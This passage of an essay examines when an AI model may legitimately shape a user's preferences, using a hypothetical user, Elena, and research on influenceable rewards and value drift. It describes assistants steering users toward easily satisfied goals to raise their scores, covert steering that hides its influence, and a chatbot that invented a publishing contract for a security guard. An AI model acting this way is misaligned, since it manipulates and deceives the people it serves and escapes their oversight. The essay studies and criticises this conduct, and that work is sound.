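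An assistant that asked Elena about everything would be unbearable, so its designers will have to make many small choices for her. Necessity does partly justify these choices. The designers should still be able to defend them in public, and Elena should be able to change them.

### Would its control ever end?

Anna's father loses control because Anna grows up and the gap between them closes. But Elena will not outgrow an assistant that improves every year, so its makers would have to design an end to its influence. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest measuring whether an AI system works as a scaffold or a crutch, partly by checking whether people can later manage without it. For Elena, the test would be whether she could find her next interest by herself.

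Trying to avoid the problem by having the assistant stick to what Elena already wants is also risky, as Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) found in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*. In their mathematical model, each person's assistant keeps a running estimate of their values, which is always somewhat out of date, and pulls them towards it. Their equations imply that if the pull is four times as strong as the assistant's rate of updating, people trail behind a steadily changing world five times as far as they would with no assistant. Elena's assistant, having learned who she was from years of email, might keep treating her as a translator long after she could have become something else.

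They also describe a "trust trap". People in the model use an assistant more when it matches their values, so a person and an assistant can lose touch with the world together while still matching each other. The results come from equations and simulations, not from observing people, and the model counts people as better off when their values fit their surroundings. By that measure, the Grimké sisters were badly off in Charleston because their values didn't fit. Tomašev and colleagues make no moral claim for the measure and accept that resistance can be a moral duty. Their result still suggests that an assistant devoted to Elena's existing values would shape her by keeping those values from changing.

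### Goals that are easy to satisfy

Having the assistant make Elena as satisfied as possible over time, by her own standards, is a flawed solution because the assistant can also change those standards.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Elena has a half-formed wish to translate poetry. She would rate a week of this slow work at 5 out of 10, and a week of word puzzles on her phone at 1. The assistant could spend four weeks getting her hooked on puzzles, after which she would rate a week of puzzles at 9 and a week of poetry at 2. If it helps her with the poetry, her weekly ratings over the year add up to 52 × 5 = 260. If it steers her to the puzzles, they add up to (4 × 1) + (48 × 9) = 436.

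An assistant that maximises her satisfaction will therefore choose the puzzles, unless somebody scores the year differently:

| Whose values score the year? | Help with poetry | Steer to puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Elena's, week by week | 260 | 436 |
| Elena's at the start of the year | 260 | 52 |
| Elena's at the end of the year | 260 | 468 |

Whenever a person's later judgment counts toward the assessment, goals that are easy to satisfy come out ahead. Elena really does enjoy the puzzles after being steered toward them. But as before, the steering produced the endorsement that is supposed to justify it, and the assistant now has an incentive to exploit this circularity.

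*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the general problem. In its framework, an AI's actions can change a person's state of mind, which determines how the person scores what the AI does. In one example, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He rates exposure to conspiracy theories at −100 before he is converted and +100 afterward. The AI's total score is therefore −100 after the first step, zero after the second and positive from the third onward.

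They prove that in simple cases of this kind, an AI that looks far enough ahead will always change the person if the changed person can be more satisfied on average than the unchanged one could be. They also argue that existing systems come close to scoring in these ways. Video recommenders resemble the week-by-week method, and training a chatbot on people's ratings of its finished answers resembles scoring by the final self.

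Judging the assistant over a shorter period would help in Elena's case, because steering overtakes the poetry only after eight weeks. But other kinds of influence bring gains at once and do harm later. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which raises a viewer's interest today but destroys trust in the recommendations over time. An assistant that looked only one step ahead would choose clickbait.

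### Which Elena should decide?

Even if her later self is an unreliable judge, letting her present self decide can also go wrong. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life. An assistant that served only his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became. Relying on present preferences can also lock people into their current views. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learned his preferences, it would try to keep him one.

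They compare eight answers. One uses the preferences that a person would have developed without the AI. But without it, Elena might have ended up watching a lot of daytime television, and the assistant would then be serving the tastes she acquired from it. Another answer, their own suggestion, lets the AI act only if every self the person could become would be at least as well off as with no AI.

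Suppose that without help, Elena would spend half the year on poetry and half on puzzles. Her present self would score that year at 156, and the puzzle-lover would score it at 286. If the assistant helps her stick to poetry, her present self's score rises to 260 and the puzzle-lover's falls to 104. The puzzle-lover therefore vetoes help that Elena wants, even though the puzzle-lover would exist only if the assistant created her. The assistant can't steer Elena towards puzzles either, because her present self would veto that.

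Carroll and colleagues conclude that every answer they considered either leaves room for bad influence or makes the AI far too cautious. They think designers cannot avoid judging which changes are legitimate. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, whose 2019 work Tomašev and colleagues cite, would give some weight to a person's past, present and expected future selves instead of choosing one. This prevents lock-in, but the assistant can still influence which future self to expect. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests that an AI should follow a change in someone's moral preferences if it reflects careful thought, and perhaps ignore it otherwise.

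That seems closer to the truth, because it depends on how the change came about instead of when. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Full-Stack Alignment* that a list of preferences leaves this out. A society that came to reject slavery and a person who came to prefer scrolling on a phone would both appear only as changes in rankings. Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to represent people's reasons for valuing things as well. If Elena gave up poetry because she found that she preferred company, knew why the assistant had suggested company and could have gone back to poetry, her later view would deserve consideration, while the puzzle-lover's approval would not count for much.

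### Limits on how far a person may change

Kanwal and Tran propose five limits on what an AI may do to a person's preferences:

- It should not set her wants, goals and values against one another.

- She should still approve of the whole course of events at the end.

- It should have a fixed budget for moving her preferences away from where they would otherwise have gone.

- It should not make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate.

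- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

Steering Elena to the puzzles could pass more of these than one would hope. A woman who wants only puzzles has little inner conflict, and she approves at the end, which is when Kanwal and Tran check for approval. An assistant that only reorders her mornings need not tell her anything false. So only the budget and the rule about options could rule out the steering.

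The budget as they define it has a defect. It adds up the distance between the person's preferences and the baseline at every step, so a change uses more of the budget the longer it lasts. If getting sober puts Martin 3 units away from where he would have been, it uses 3 units every week, or 156 in a year. A three-week craze at the same distance uses 9. Ruth would have used up most budgets by the summer.

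Kanwal and Tran admit that comparing people with how they would have developed without intervention works badly when they are already on a path that involves addiction or violence. They therefore allow other baselines, such as what a human tutor would have done, but the verdict in most hard cases then depends on which baseline is chosen. None of their limits requires the person's consent. Laukkonen and colleagues do call for consent, and distinguish "consented guidance", where users authorise a system to help them live up to their own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", where someone else sets the goals. Elena would need to authorise something looser, since she hasn't settled on any higher goals yet.

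### Would the developer be pleased?

Hare thought that an educator is pleased when a former pupil disagrees with him as an equal. Suppose that after six months Elena writes to the company behind her assistant to say that she is teaching English three evenings a week, thinks much of the assistant's advice was wrong, and is cancelling her subscription. The engineers who read her letter might be delighted, but what the company measures and what it pays its managers for are better evidence of whether it welcomes her independence. If it has targets for keeping users or charges by use, her departure counts as a loss. Anderson and colleagues point out that such targets and prices reward continued conversation even when less of it would be better.

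So a company might fail Hare's test even if everyone in it passes. Parents can have bad incentives too, as the lonely farmer did, but a bad parent shapes a few children, and teachers and neighbours may notice, whereas a developer shapes millions of people. In the model of Tomašev and colleagues, values set by the developer make different communities more alike even when their members hardly influence one another.

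A developer could make itself easier to trust by charging a flat fee and publishing how many users come to need the assistant less. Laukkonen and colleagues, some of whom work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, also propose separating a model's abilities from the values that guide it, so that an educational charity, for example, could sell parents a version for home schooling. Elena could then choose her guide, much as Martin chose Ruth, but she might choose one that flatters her. Anderson and colleagues cite evidence that flattering models make people more dependent on them and less inclined to act for others' benefit.

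### Three versions of Elena's year

The conditions for justified shaping give different results depending on whether Elena asked for help, the assistant steered her unasked but openly, or it steered her in secret:

| Condition | She asks | Open steering | Covert steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| She cannot yet assess reasons on the matter | Not for the new interest, but she can assess the offer | She could have assessed an offer | She could have assessed an offer |
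| Leaving her alone would not leave her unshaped | True | True, but it could ask | True, but it could ask |
| The shaper can defend the content to others | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, but nobody will ask |
| The shaping builds up her power to revise it | Yes, if it explains itself | Only if she keeps noticing it | No |
| Control ends | On a date she agreed to | When she tells it to stop | Not by her choice |
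| Someone can hold the shaper to account | Yes | Yes | No |

Elena tells the assistant that she would like to care about something again but does not know what. It suggests trying three things for six weeks each: a class where volunteers teach English to newly arrived families, a choir, and poetry. It explains why it chose each, says it cannot predict which will suit her, and encourages her to discuss them with her sister. The arrangement stops after eighteen weeks unless she renews it. This is justified because she is in much the same position as Callard's music student, and her request matters more than any resemblance she has to a child.

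The best reply is that her request shows less than it seems to, because she is low and might agree to anything, and the assistant wrote the list. Ji calls this the illusion of opting, in which people seem to make a momentous choice but a system has already determined which futures look realistic or worth wanting. Ji begins with a security guard in Guangdong, China, who worked twelve-hour shifts and wrote poems. Over several months, a chatbot praised the poems, claimed to have negotiated a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan, and sent him to a real place in his town to sign it, but nobody came. He printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation.

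The guard had presumably welcomed every step, so welcoming help is not enough to justify it. But his case mainly supports the safeguards in Elena's arrangement. Her assistant admits what it cannot predict, and the choir and her sister are outside the conversation. Refusing to help her would leave her to choose from whatever her phone showed her next.

**It steers her openly.** Suppose Elena asks only for help with job applications. The assistant helps, but also tells her that her chances are poor and that she seems to sleep better after a day with other people. It says it will put the English class at the top of her list every morning until she tells it not to. Telling her these things is fine, since Mill allowed unasked advice and Martin's brother gives plenty of it. Reordering her list is not justified, because the assistant could have asked her in the same message whether she wanted that.

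A defender can say that the people who most need direction are the least likely to ask for it. Someone feeling as low as Elena may ignore a question but go to a class that keeps appearing in front of her. She knows what the assistant is doing and can tell it to stop, and friends push one another like this all the time. I find nothing wrong with a small push that lasts a week or two.

 But the defence weakens with time, because after a year her silence may only mean that she has stopped noticing.

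A friend who pushes too hard also risks the friendship, while an assistant can push a million people without losing anything. *Behavior Latticing* warns that people may feel uncomfortable about how much a system can infer about them, especially when its insights sound critical. The assistant may also be wrong about what is good for Elena. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests whether AI models help simulated users with very unusual values, such as caring more about palindromes than money, or steer them back to conventional benefits. Elena may want to spend the winter applying for jobs she will not get, because she thinks it shabby to give up. The assistant can tell her once that it disagrees, and should then help her with the applications.

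**The assistant steers her covertly.** In the last version, it mentions none of this. It lets job adverts drop down her inbox, replies warmly when she talks about the neighbour's son and flatly when she talks about agencies, and uses the English class as its example when she asks about bus routes. By next autumn she is teaching twice a week, enjoys it, and believes she found it by herself.

This is not justified, even if Elena ends up exactly where she would have been if she had asked. Ji borrows the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting for a new life, which means facing the change and taking it up as one's own, and drifting into one. Elena drifted but thinks she opted. Nobody else is likely to find out either, since the method Sharma and colleagues used depends on users expressing regret. Elena would probably have none, and if she did, she would not know to blame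 the assistant.

The strongest defence of covert steering is that telling Elena would spoil it. A prescribed interest can feel like homework, and a good parent may leave the piano open without saying why. A host who seats two lonely guests together does not announce the reason. If the assistant had asked, Elena might have refused and spent another year alone.

But the assistant could ask Elena whether she would like it to place a few things where she will come across them, without saying which, and tell her that she can call it off or see the full list at any time. This keeps most of the surprise. If she says no, steering her anyway overrides a refusal, which Anna at two was too young to give. The host's influence also ends with dinner, whereas the assistant decides what Elena sees every day.

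Elena may be so low that she cannot consider any question. She would then be more like a small child than she is in any of the three versions, but only for a time. The assistant could put her in touch with her sister or a doctor, and ask her about the English class when she is well enough to answer.
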